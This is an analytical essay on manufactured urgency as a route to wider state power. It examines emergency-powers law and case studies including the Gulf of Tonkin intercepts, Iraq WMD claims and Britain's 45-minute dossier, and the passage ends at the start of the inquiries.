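# Manufactured urgency and the ticking-bomb argument as routes to wider state power

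## What officials claim when they say there is no time

Constitutional governments act slowly on purpose. Legislators debate, committees hear witnesses, and courts can stop an unlawful order. Most also have a faster process for crises. In *Manufactured Emergencies*, a law-review note on American practice, Riegelhaupt counts 178 countries whose constitutions explicitly provide for emergency rule. Officials who want to use the faster process have to explain why the ordinary one won't do, and they usually say there is no time for it.

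An *urgency claim* is a statement that harm will become unavoidable unless someone acts within a stated or implied time. The *response window* is the time between learning of a danger and the last moment when anyone can prevent its harm. *Scrutiny time* is the time legislators, courts or independent experts need to check the claim before anyone grants or uses the power it is meant to justify. If the window is shorter than scrutiny time, checking first means acting too late, so an official who wants to avoid the check has a motive to make the window look short. *Manufactured urgency* means presenting a response window as shorter than one's own evidence supports in order to obtain authority.

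In 1942 Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the military commander on the US West Coast, placed people of Japanese ancestry under curfew and then ordered them out of the region. Gordon Hirabayashi challenged the orders and lost before the Supreme Court in 1943, where government lawyers argued that after Pearl Harbor there had been no time to examine each resident's loyalty. DeWitt had given another reason in his original report. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Court Overturns Japanese-American's 1942 Curfew Conviction* (1986), he wrote, "It was not that there was insufficient time", and held that racial traits made it impossible to separate the loyal from the disloyal, so more time would not have helped. War Department officials then revised the report and tried to destroy every copy of the original, as the 9th Circuit recounted in *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987). The Justice Department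 lawyers who prepared the government's briefs did not know that the original existed. An archival researcher found the one surviving copy in 1982.

### The four parts of an urgency claim

The government asked the justices to accept four claims: that residents of Japanese ancestry would help Japan attack the coast (the harm), that there was too little time for individual hearings (the window), that everyone of that ancestry should be removed (the remedy), and that the military had the power to do this to civilians, including citizens, without any finding about the person concerned (the authority). Every urgency claim has these four parts, though speakers seldom lay them out. They usually argue for the harm, which is the vivid part, and leave the audience to assume the rest.

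A threat can be grave without being near. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that leaving Saddam Hussein with weapons of mass destruction for a few more months or years was "not an option". A month later Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector, reported that inspectors had found no such weapons, that Iraq was now cooperating, and that they could complete its disarmament within months. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), a study of how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war, includes both statements. Everyone there accepted that such weapons were dangerous, but Powell and Blix disagreed about whether there was time to disarm Iraq through inspections. The US government's own intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that Hussein was unlikely to use such weapons in an unprovoked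 attack on the United States.

A threat can also be near, or already present, without calling for new powers. When protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025 included some violence, President Trump took control of National Guard troops over the governor's objection. The law he invoked covers cases in which the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Yet Goitein points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that federal agents continued their enforcement throughout the protests. She directs a programme on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute, and is a declared critic of these deployments, but her point is a logical one, that the disorder, though real, did not prove that the ordinary forces had failed. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1866, in *Ex parte Milligan*. Justice Davis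 wrote that a threatened invasion could not justify martial law, and that the invasion had to be real and serious enough to close the courts.

### How a stated window can be wrong

Officials can be wrong about how much time there is without deceiving anyone. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), a Yale Law Journal essay with the same title as Riegelhaupt's note, draws the clearest distinction between error and deception. It defines a manufactured emergency as a policy problem whose nature or scope someone has fabricated or exaggerated "beyond reasonable parameters". It treats a good-faith misjudgment of a problem's severity as an excusable mistake. What distinguishes officials who manufacture an emergency is their willingness to lie about why they are acting and what ends the power will serve.

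*Honest error* is therefore the first possibility to consider. Before UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, many independent experts had reasons to think the country likely had active chemical and biological weapons programmes, though they were probably wrong. The Bush administration shared the mistake, but its officials said they knew the programmes existed.

Officials can also mislead through *omission of known doubts*. Shortly before Congress voted on the use of force in October 2002, the administration released part of a secret intelligence estimate on Iraq and, by Kaufmann's count, withheld forty caveats and official dissents. One of these concerned how much time there was to respond. The State Department's intelligence bureau would not "project a timeline" for the completion of a nuclear programme that it did not see under way. A legislator who read only the released part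 could not tell that government analysts disputed whether there was any deadline. This kind of error is probably the hardest to catch, since every sentence the official speaks may have some support. An unnamed official told ABC News afterwards that the administration had not lied and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, goes further and finds plain lying too easy an explanation, because much of what Bush and his allies said about threat lay well within the normal language of national security, on the left as well as the right.

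Proving a deliberate falsehood requires evidence of what the speaker knew, which is rare. The case of South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol comes close to providing it. Late on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, saying that "anti-state forces" behind the opposition had made it inevitable, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. The danger he described was a deadlock between his government and an opposition-led legislature. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* traces the planning as far back as October 2023, fourteen months earlier. Armed forces plan for many contingencies, so an early plan does not by itself prove a later claim false, but more than a year of preparation casts doubt on Yoon's claim that events forced him to declare martial law that night.

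The *self-made deadline* differs from all of these because the date is real, but officials created it by delaying or by choosing when a time limit would start. In 2025 Trump took command of the police force of Washington, D.C., under a law that allows a president thirty days of control unless Congress extends it. As the thirty days ran out, he threatened to declare a national emergency if Congress did not act, though the limit applied only because he had invoked the law. Goitein adds that no national-emergency power covers the city's police. A self-made deadline becomes manufactured urgency only when the speaker passes it off as something the danger imposed.

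The Yale essay's line is hard to apply because good faith is a state of mind, and outsiders see only conduct. The essay therefore treats certain conduct as evidence, arguing that judges should stop deferring to officials who show an utter disregard for the truth or who deliberately avoid the people with relevant expertise. For example, a small group of aides drafted the first version of Trump's 2017 ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. They bypassed the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Council's regular process, which were best able to judge how urgent the matter was. Such evidence is suggestive at best, because officials facing a true emergency skip the same steps.

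### What urgency unlocks in law

In the United States, presidents gain emergency powers mainly through the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651). A declaration under the Act only activates standby powers that Congress has written into other statutes. Goitein counts 137 such provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Some would let a president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. The president must declare the emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), and specify which provisions he means to use. The Act does not define "emergency", so the president initially decides what counts as one.

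The president can end an emergency under the Act by proclamation. It also lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the ninety days before. Presidents have renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 for 25 years in a row, most recently under Trump, as Truthout reported. Congress can also end an emergency by enacting a joint resolution, and each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on one. A committee has fifteen calendar days to report the resolution, and the chamber then has three days to vote. The original Act gave Congress more control because the two chambers could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. An amendment, set out in the notes to the U.S. Code, substituted the joint resolution, which a president can veto, so in practice Congress needs either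 the president's consent or two-thirds of both chambers.

Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a border wall and accepted a 35-day partial government shutdown rather than sign spending bills without it. On 15 February 2019 he signed a bill containing $1.375 billion for the wall and, the same day, declared an emergency to redirect about $3.6 billion of military money to it. He then told reporters that he could have built the wall over a longer period, adding, "I didn't need to do this." Goitein notes that unlawful crossings were near a forty-year low. In the proclamation Trump did cite more recent pressures, a sharp rise in families arriving and a shortage of detention space, but he also called large-scale unlawful migration "long-standing", which fits poorly with a sudden crisis.

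According to Riegelhaupt, the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and the declaration stood. The procedure works when a president does not resist. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by a joint resolution that became law on 10 April 2023, according to the U.S. Code. Criticism of the Act has grown since. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that Congress should begin limiting these powers now. Presidents of both parties have been tempted to use them. In 2022, after Congress had failed to legislate, President Biden tried to cancel student debt through an emergency power, and the Supreme Court stopped him.

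An *authorisation of military force* works differently, because it is a statute in which Congress consents in advance to the use of armed force, normally against a named adversary. In October 2002, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force against Iraq, and many of them named the nuclear threat as a main reason. Legislators have far more leverage before such a vote than after fighting begins. Trump launched a war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Senate to vote on resolution to halt the Iran war*, the House had voted three times to halt it by late September, and the Senate passed one such resolution in June, but Republicans reversed course the next day.

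*Fast-track legislation* is a bill that a legislature passes in days by shortening or skipping its ordinary stages. Members lose committee hearings, outside witnesses and time to read the text. Those stages also matter to judges. When the Supreme Court upheld an economic regulation in *Carolene Products* (1938), Justice Harlan Fiske Stone stressed that Congress had acted after an extensive investigation and after hearing scientists and health experts. Courts still tend to defer to legislatures that skip such inquiries.

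Urgency can also produce an order that takes effect before a court reviews it. On the night South Korean President Yoon declared martial law, more than 1,700 troops went to the National Assembly and to offices of the Election Commission, according to I-CONnect, the blog of a constitutional-law journal. The Korean constitution allows martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The order lasted six hours. Four months later, the Constitutional Court held that judges may review such a declaration (The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*) and removed Yoon by eight votes to none (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

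Six hours of martial law did limited damage, but other orders are harder to undo. In 2025 Trump used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798 that requires no emergency declaration, to send 137 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador as alleged gang members. Goitein writes that most had no criminal record. A judge who rules after the flight has left is too late to stop their removal. Even a clear defeat in court may change little. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs because they exceeded the statute he had relied on, but he kept most of them in place under other laws, according to The Business Times' *How Congress can give Americans what they want*.

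### Two theories of how the claim works

Political scientists have studied such claims under the heading of *threat inflation*, which means presenting a danger as larger, likelier or nearer than a disinterested reading of the evidence would. Kaufmann offers four signs, any one of which is enough:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another;
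- a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence;
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Hussein's weapons from his intentions and his intentions from his weapons.

Kaufmann finds all four in the Iraq debate. His larger claim concerns the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that open debate in a mature democracy weeds out bad arguments for war. He argues that open debate failed to do this in 2002 and 2003, although much of the evidence against the administration was available before the invasion. Support for invading rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent the following March. Kaufmann attributes the failure to five causes. One was the shock of the September 11 attacks. He thinks the other four belong to the structure of American politics: the administration's power to redefine the issue, its control of intelligence, the authority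 of the presidency, and the weakness of the press, independent experts and the opposition.

Kaufmann concedes that nobody can predict the future from a single case. His explanation is also disputed. In Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), *Selling the Market Short?*, he and Ronald Krebs disagree about what the marketplace of ideas did. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, treats overstatement as a tradition among leaders who need public sacrifice, and gives an example from 1947. If so, the Iraq campaign may have been an extreme case of an ordinary practice, and a theory based on it alone cannot show how often the practice leads to disaster.

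Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out *securitisation* theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Under the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, demands measures outside normal politics, and wins the audience's acceptance. The demand alone is only a "securitising move". The theory explains why an official might call migration or trade a matter of national survival to take it out of ordinary bargaining. On this reading, Yoon made a securitising move but did not win the audience's acceptance. But the theory deliberately leaves aside whether the threat is real, so it cannot separate a true alarm from a manufactured one. It also fits the border wall badly. Majorities in both chambers rejected Trump's claim, but he kept the power because the National Emergencies Act did not require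 him to convince them.

### Why outsiders cannot check the window

Outsiders can often judge whether a harm would be serious, as a nuclear weapon in hostile hands would be, but estimates of how soon it will happen usually rest on intercepts, informants and analysts' assessments that only the executive holds. The executive also decides how much of this evidence to release. Serving analysts who disagree risk retaliation if they speak, and Kaufmann observes that many more leaks came after the invasion of Iraq than during the debate about it. Critics without access to the evidence argue at a disadvantage even when they are right. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the international inspectors by 52 percent to 36.

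Some of this secrecy has a good reason. Presidents have kept planned strikes from Congress for fear of leaks, and a warning that exposes its source may end further warnings from that source. Withholding evidence therefore doesn't prove bad faith. But it makes a claim of urgency hard to check, because the secret evidence could show whether time is short, and officials cite the lack of time as the reason not to wait for it. In the Hirabayashi case, the secrecy extended even to the government's own lawyers and lasted nearly forty years. The dissents on Iraq became public in July 2003, nine months after Congress voted and four months after the invasion.

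## Gulf of Tonkin: a doubtful report and a vote within three days

On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them in the dark, but no boats had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that day, and on 7 August Congress gave him open-ended authority to use force in Southeast Asia. Officials seldom release all the secret evidence behind a claim of urgency, but they released most of it for the Gulf of Tonkin forty-one years later.

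The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, held messages that pointed to this from the start. Its historian Robert Hanyok pieced them together in a study for a classified journal in 2001. The agency released the study in late 2005, with more than 140 other documents, after an outside researcher requested it and took the matter to the New York Times. The newspaper reported that senior NSA officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq, according to *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), a notice from the National Security Archive, a private research institute.

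### A real attack, and no call for a vote

The United States was running two operations off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. In the Desoto patrols, a destroyer sailed along the coast with a van of intercept equipment lashed to its deck. In OPLAN 34A, South Vietnamese and other crews raided coastal targets in fast boats, following Pentagon plans. Different offices ran the two programmes, but North Vietnam had little reason to think they were separate.

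On the night of 30 July raiders shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. On 2 August the destroyer USS Maddox was patrolling near Hon Me. That morning the NSA warned American commands in the region, but not the Maddox, that North Vietnam might react more severely than usual to the patrol because of the raids. In the afternoon three torpedo boats closed on the ship. The Maddox fired three warning shots, the boats launched torpedoes that missed, and American jets disabled one boat and damaged the other two. A single machine-gun bullet hit the destroyer. Hanyok points out in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the administration insisted the North Vietnamese had fired first.

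Johnson responded to this attack, the real one, with a protest note. He wanted the matter played down and ordered no reprisal. Intercepted orders to the boats contradicted one another, and officials thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. On 3 August Johnson announced that the patrol would continue with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and would destroy any attacker. That night raiders shelled a radar station at Vinh Son, and North Vietnam accused the destroyers of taking part.

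### Sixteen hours in Washington

Vietnam was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the night battle of 4 August took place during the morning in Washington. The times below come from Hanyok and the U.S. Naval Institute's 2008 magazine article *Truth About Tonkin*. Some may be an hour out, because the ships, the analysts and the Pentagon set their clocks differently.

| Washington time, 4 August | Event |
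|---|---|
| 7.40 a.m. | Washington receives an intelligence warning that North Vietnam may attack the patrol that night |
| 9.25 a.m. | Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, tells Johnson that an attack is imminent |
| 10.00 a.m. | The destroyers signal that they are under attack |
| 1.27 p.m. | Captain John Herrick, commanding the patrol from the Maddox, reports his doubts |
| By 2.00 p.m. | Johnson has approved a strike for 7.00 p.m. |
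| 2.48 p.m. | Herrick says that the first ambush was genuine but that the rest is confusing |
| Mid-afternoon | The NSA issues a translation in which North Vietnam appears to admit losing two ships |
| 4.08 p.m. | McNamara asks Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, whether there may have been no attack |
| Just before 5.00 p.m. | McNamara and the joint chiefs meet and conclude that the attack happened |
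| 5.23 p.m. | Sharp says the intercepted message "pins it down better than anything so far" |
| 11.36 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

Herrick had good reasons for doubt. The night was stormy, with waves of up to six feet, and one important radar on each destroyer was out of order. Contacts appeared on the remaining screens from every direction and then vanished. The two crews fired hundreds of shells and counted more than twenty torpedoes. Commander James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low over the ships for more than ninety minutes, saw "nothing there but black water and American firepower". Herrick came to think that the sonar operators had been hearing the noise of their own ship's propellers bouncing off the rudder during hard turns. He recommended a "complete evaluation before any further action" and wanted aircraft to search for wreckage in daylight.

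Washington decided the attack was real about three and a half hours after Herrick reported his doubts. Sharp advised McNamara to hold the strike until they had a definite indication of what had happened. McNamara agreed to wait for a report but left the strike order in force, so preparations continued. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that everyone wanted the intercepts quickly and "they didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze it".

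McNamara and the chiefs relied on five points: a searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy, someone had seen the cockpit lights of a boat, a North Vietnamese boat had fired on two aircraft, North Vietnam had "sacrificed" two boats, and Sharp believed there had been an attack. The last three points rested on a single NSA translation, which was wrong. The third and fourth came from it, and it had also convinced Sharp.

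### How analysts misread the intercepts

The first mistake was the morning's warning. Marines at Phu Bai, a listening post in South Vietnam, had intercepted part of a message telling three boats to prepare for "military operations". The text named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long movement, such as a voyage. The Marines took it to mean an attack on the destroyers and sent out an alert at the highest priority. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling, but their lower-priority report came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

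Herrick did not know that the alert was an interpretation and took it for an intercepted plan of attack, so his crews expected torpedo boats that night. At almost the moment they opened fire, Phu Bai reported that two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August, one of them named in the alert, were about to be towed to port for repairs.

No North Vietnamese boats were in a position to have made the attack. NSA analysts suggested that other boats had come from a base at Quang Khe. Hanyok calculates that they would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58 percent above their top speed, to reach the place where the Maddox first detected them. They also carried no torpedoes. On 2 August American listeners had heard the North Vietnamese track the ship, order the attack and pass messages between boats. On the night of 4 August they heard none of this, and the last accurate position the North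 Vietnamese had for the destroyers was hours old.

The translation that convinced McNamara contained several errors:

- San Miguel's version had North Vietnam losing "two comrades". The NSA's version had it losing "two ships". The comrades were probably casualties of the fight on 2 August.
- NSA analysts had joined two messages into one. The second carried its own serial number and probably described flares or star shells that the Americans themselves had fired on 4 August.
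- The North Vietnamese had logged the first message barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Allowing for the time to write, encode and relay it, its author must have begun at about the moment the supposed battle did, too early to report its losses. The NSA left the log time off the translation.

One linguist remembered that the analysts were unsure which day's fighting the message described. They settled on 4 August because they had intercepted it during the reported battle, a choice Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". Washington received their conclusion as confirmation that the battle had taken place.

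The NSA's conduct over the following days is harder to excuse as haste. On 6 August it issued a summary claiming that North Vietnamese messages "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack. As evidence, its analysts quoted the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy", in which Khoai was probably the torpedo squadron's commander. The original message was an instruction about what a boat must do when it met the enemy in future. Also on 6 August, American listeners intercepted a North Vietnamese review of the recent fighting, which covered 2 August and the American raids of 5 August and mentioned no battle in between. The NSA never used it. Hanyok counts fifty-nine intelligence reports relevant to 4 August. A chronology of the crisis that an NSA officer compiled in October included only the six that could suggest an attack.

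### The dispute over intent

Hanyok accuses no one of inventing an attack, and he finds no conspiracy, no manufactured intercepts and no document ordering anyone to slant the evidence. He also rejects the idea that the White House pressured the analysts, since those involved firmly denied it. He thinks the analysts believed the Navy and explained away whatever did not fit. But he calls the summaries from late on 4 August "deliberately skewed", because the selection of evidence consistently supported the same conclusion and continued long after the crisis had passed. The U.S. Naval Institute article overstates his findings when it says he found some intercepts falsified. He describes genuine fragments that analysts took out of context, and changes in translation that he cannot explain.

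With its next batch of documents the NSA released a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), by Louis Giles, its director of policy and records. Giles accepts that no second attack took place but denies that anyone skewed or withheld intelligence. He thinks the Marines' warning was prudent, because most commanders would rather have a false alarm than no warning. He says that the NSA sent its reports promptly to the CIA, the joint chiefs and others, that the doubt about "comrades" and "ships" reached Johnson, and that the October chronology was for internal use. He argues that the strikes rested mainly on what sailors had seen, and quotes McNamara telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

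Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The words Giles quotes came from a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, and McNamara merely agreed with them. The Vietnamese for "comrades" is *dong chi* and the word for a boat is *tau*, so whoever told Johnson that the phrase could mean either one was wrong. Giles had suggested that the NSA destroyed the missing Vietnamese text as routine waste, but Hanyok replies that the missing papers were finished, numbered reports, and that the NSA kept its other such reports on the episode. He also cites a memorandum of 31 August 1964 showing that the chronology began as a joint review for the heads of two intelligence agencies.

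Hanyok's argument is stronger on most of these points, but the 1968 transcript supports Giles more than Hanyok acknowledges. Just before Symington's remark, McNamara had answered "Yes" when asked whether he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts. Johnson had approved a strike before the NSA issued its translation, though the telephone records suggest that the translation mattered because it ended the hesitation. In an earlier internal NSA account, signals intelligence has a larger role, as the principal basis for Johnson's decision to use the incident in his approach to Congress.

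Giles also has a point about distribution. About two hours before the planes took off, the NSA reported that none of the three boats named in the morning's warning seemed to have taken part. But its analysts then guessed that other boats had, so a hurried reader would still have concluded that there had been an attack. No single document settles the question of intent, and Hanyok infers it from the pattern of what the NSA used and left out. In the 2001 study he wrote that one can "easily deduce the deliberate nature of these actions". In his reply to Giles he was slightly more cautious and called the effort to make the intercepts fit "most likely deliberate".

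### What the vote was urgent for

By the time Johnson's request for a resolution reached Congress on 5 August, he had already taken whatever action the reported attack called for, without a vote. Navy planes had taken off late in the evening of 4 August, Washington time, bombed almost all of North Vietnam's naval installations and destroyed an oil depot at Vinh. North Vietnamese forces had shot down two of the planes, killing one pilot and capturing the other.

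In his message Johnson asked Congress to act promptly, partly because the country was entering three months of election campaigning and he wanted hostile governments to see no division in it. Congress approved his determination "to take all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" on American forces "and to prevent further aggression". It also declared the United States prepared, "as the President determines", to use armed force to help any state under the Southeast Asian defence treaty that asked for it. Johnson had just shown that he did not think he needed permission to answer an attack on American ships. The resolution gave him wider authority to prevent further aggression and defend treaty states, which Congress did not need to grant by any particular date in August.

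Officials had drafted that wider authority before any incident occurred. In June 1964 William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs, prepared a resolution that would let the president commit forces to defend any country in Southeast Asia threatened by communist aggression or subversion. The president would judge the extent of the threat and choose the response. Johnson held the resolution back for fear of spoiling the moderate image he was cultivating for the November election. The June text shows that this authority was not designed in response to the attacks that officials described to Congress in August, but it does not show that anyone planned or welcomed a false report.

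Congress could have spent weeks on the resolution without delaying any operation that Johnson ordered under it. On 18 September two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the joint chiefs ordered a search for the next morning. It found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson ordered no strike. The sustained bombing of North Vietnam began only after an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965.

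A quick vote had some value as a signal, because North Vietnam might have read a long debate as weakness, and a show of unity is more useful in the week of an attack than a month later. That was a reason for Congress to pass a short statement backing the strikes, but not to decide in the same three days how much force a president could use across a whole region.

The Senate's Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees jointly questioned McNamara on 6 August. Wayne Morse, a Democrat from Oregon, asked whether the coastal raids might have provoked the North Vietnamese. McNamara replied that the Navy "was not associated with, was not aware of, any South Vietnamese actions". But on the morning after the first attack, he had told Johnson about the raids in a call that Johnson recorded, saying, "There's no question but what that had bearing on it." On 4 August John McCone, the CIA director,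 told the National Security Council that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their offshore islands".

McNamara was also still looking for proof. On the day he testified, a defence intelligence official told the NSA that its latest summary was "insufficient for his purposes". The agency asked the intercept team on the Maddox for anything that would prove an attack, and within five hours, early on 7 August, the team replied that it had nothing. Later that day the House passed the resolution 416 to 0 and the Senate passed it 88 to 2. Johnson said that it was like Grandma's nightshirt, because "it covers everything". Morse argued that it handed the president a power to make war that the Constitution gives to Congress. Ernest Gruening of Alaska, the other dissenter, argued that the United States had no business fighting in Vietnam.

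### Would Congress have agreed anyway?

Defenders of the vote can point out that the first attack was real. It took place in daylight, and an NSA history notes that messages were intercepted both before and after it. But Johnson had thought it deserved a protest note, and the two attacks together made a much stronger case than the first alone. A single clash near an island that raiders had just shelled could have been a mistake, while a second attack in deep water, after a public warning, looked like a policy. Senators who knew about the raids would have had reason to ask which it was.

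Senior officials may well have believed in the second attack on 4 August. The National Security Archive says that they did not know about the gaps in the intelligence, and McNamara still found the evidence for an attack convincing when he wrote his memoirs thirty years later. If so, the strikes were a hasty mistake by people who had been told to wait, rather than manufactured urgency. The case for manufactured urgency is stronger on the resolution. McNamara hid what he knew about the raids from the committees, and an answer to Morse's question would have weakened the claim that North Vietnam was attacking without cause. Even so, no document shows officials privately agreeing that there was plenty of time. Within days Johnson was joking that the sailors had been shooting at flying fish, which suggests that his confidence in the reported attack did not last much longer than the debate.

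Congress might have passed the resolution in any case. The presidential election was three months away, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was attacking Johnson from a more hawkish position, and only two members voted no. Hanyok argues that a resolution tied to a real incident could later have been judged on its merits. Because the administration tied it to 4 August, doubts about that night led people to doubt the administration's honesty. Goldwater said in 1972 that he had had no reason to doubt that Johnson's account was legitimate.

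With more time, senators would probably have changed the resolution's wording before they changed their votes. In a few weeks, they could have limited the authority to attacks on American forces or set an end date. Instead, the resolution stayed in force until 1971. The Foreign Relations Committee reopened the question in 1968 under William Fulbright, who had steered the resolution through the Senate. The intelligence it received was the NSA's chronology, which included six of the fifty-nine reports.

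## Iraq's "45 minutes": a time figure that lost its meaning

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraqi forces could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order to use them. Newspapers presented this as how quickly Iraq could attack British people. The figure came from a secret report about moving ammunition on a battlefield and did not measure how much warning Britain would get. Officials in the Gulf of Tonkin case relied on reports of an attack that never happened, whereas British officials and journalists repeated a number that hardly changed from one document to the next but dropped the words that explained what it measured.

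### What the 45 minutes measured

At the end of August 2002, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) circulated a report from a source it considered established and reliable, who was passing on what his sub-sources had told him. According to the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler, the report put the time needed to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack at 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. The committee thought that a military expert would expect a figure of this kind, and that a well-organised unit might hope to do better. A specialist would have found it more significant that Iraq seemed to keep such munitions near the front, with a chain of command ready to use them.

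The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and other senior officials to agree assessments for ministers. In its assessment of 9 September, the JIC wrote that munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". Its staff had concluded that the figure in the SIS report was the time needed to move battlefield munitions from forward stores to units already chosen to fire them. They left this out of the assessment, so ministers could not tell from it whether the figure applied to artillery shells or ballistic missiles.

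Most members of the JIC did not know how the information had reached SIS. John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, told Sir John Chilcot's official Iraq Inquiry (2016) that just before the invasion he was still asking how many separate lines of reporting there were.

In the same assessment, the JIC judged that Saddam Hussein would probably not use chemical or biological weapons before an attack on Iraq, because doing so would increase support for the Americans. So the 45 minutes would probably begin only after a war had started. The figure mattered to soldiers massing in Kuwait, but it was not how long Britain would have to respond to a threat. The JIC also cited a report, less well known than the 45-minute claim, that Iraq had "lost" the ability to make warheads that could spread chemical or biological agents, and would need six months to recover it.

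### How the qualifications disappeared

British officials had trouble explaining why they had to act in 2002. In July, Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, asked Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, "Why now?" and said he did not think they had an answer. Armitage replied that it was better to be right than to hurry. On 3 September, Tony Blair, the prime minister, announced that he would publish a dossier, and Scarlett's staff wrote the new version in about two weeks.

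| Date | Text | What it contained | What had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | SIS report | Munitions take 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move into place | |
| 9 September | JIC assessment | Munitions could be with units and ready to fire within 20-45 minutes | The staff's view that these were battlefield munitions |
| 10 September | Draft dossier | Iraq could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes of the order | The 20 minutes, and the word "munitions" |
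| 16 September | Draft dossier | Iraq's military "may be able" to deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes | |
| 19 September | Draft dossier | Iraq's military "are able" to do so | The word "may" |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword | Some weapons of mass destruction would be ready within 45 minutes of an order | Any sign that the claim rested on one source |
| 24-25 September | Newspapers | "45 minutes from attack" (*Evening Standard*); "Brits 45 mins from doom" (*The Sun*) | The order, and the battlefield |

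Replacing "munitions" with "weapons of mass destruction" probably distorted the claim most. British officials used the phrase for mustard-gas shells as well as nuclear bombs. Chilcot's team concluded that ministers, by repeatedly using it without further detail, probably made Iraq look more dangerous than the JIC's assessments supported.

Specialists objected to the dossier's wording before it was published. On 17 September a member of the Defence Intelligence Staff, which analysed intelligence for the Ministry of Defence, wrote that the 45-minute claim in the draft's summary was "rather strong since it is based on a single source" and proposed "intelligence suggests" instead. Brian Jones, who led the staff's section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, also recorded his concerns. His superiors thought that a new SIS report of 11 September justified the dossier's certainty about Iraqi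 chemical weapons, but SIS kept that report from Jones and his staff to protect the source. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, had told Blair on 12 September that this source was unproven. The Committee of Privy Counsellors later found that Jones had been right about both the 45-minute claim and the chemical weapons.

Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, largely wrote the foreword. In his draft of 16 September, he stated plainly that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London or any other part of Britain. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, asked him to make clear that Saddam "could not attack us at the moment". The published foreword omitted the sentence about London but, as The Herald recalled after the inquiry, included the 45-minute claim.

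The first broadcast mention of the figure came on the morning of publication, when a guest on the BBC's *Today* programme called the dossier cautious on the whole but picked out two lines "designed to make headlines for the tabloids": that Iraq could deploy weapons within 45 minutes, and that it could reach the British bases on Cyprus. The first line was about battlefield munitions and the second about long-range missiles. Together they implied that missiles could hit British troops on Cyprus within 45 minutes, which no intelligence supported. Butler's committee wrote to some 60 editors to ask whether officials had steered them to the figure. All who replied said that nobody had guided them to particular passages before publication, though some journalists seem to have had their attention drawn to the foreword afterwards. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, later testified that he had known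 the figure referred to battlefield munitions, but that he did not know why the government had not corrected the headlines.

### What the inquiries could settle

In May 2003, two months after the invasion, the BBC reported that the government had probably known the 45-minute claim was wrong and had ordered the dossier to be "sexed up". In early July the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that the claim had not deserved its prominence, because it came from a single uncorroborated source. The source for the BBC's report, the weapons expert David Kelly, died later that month, and the government asked Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the circumstances of his death.

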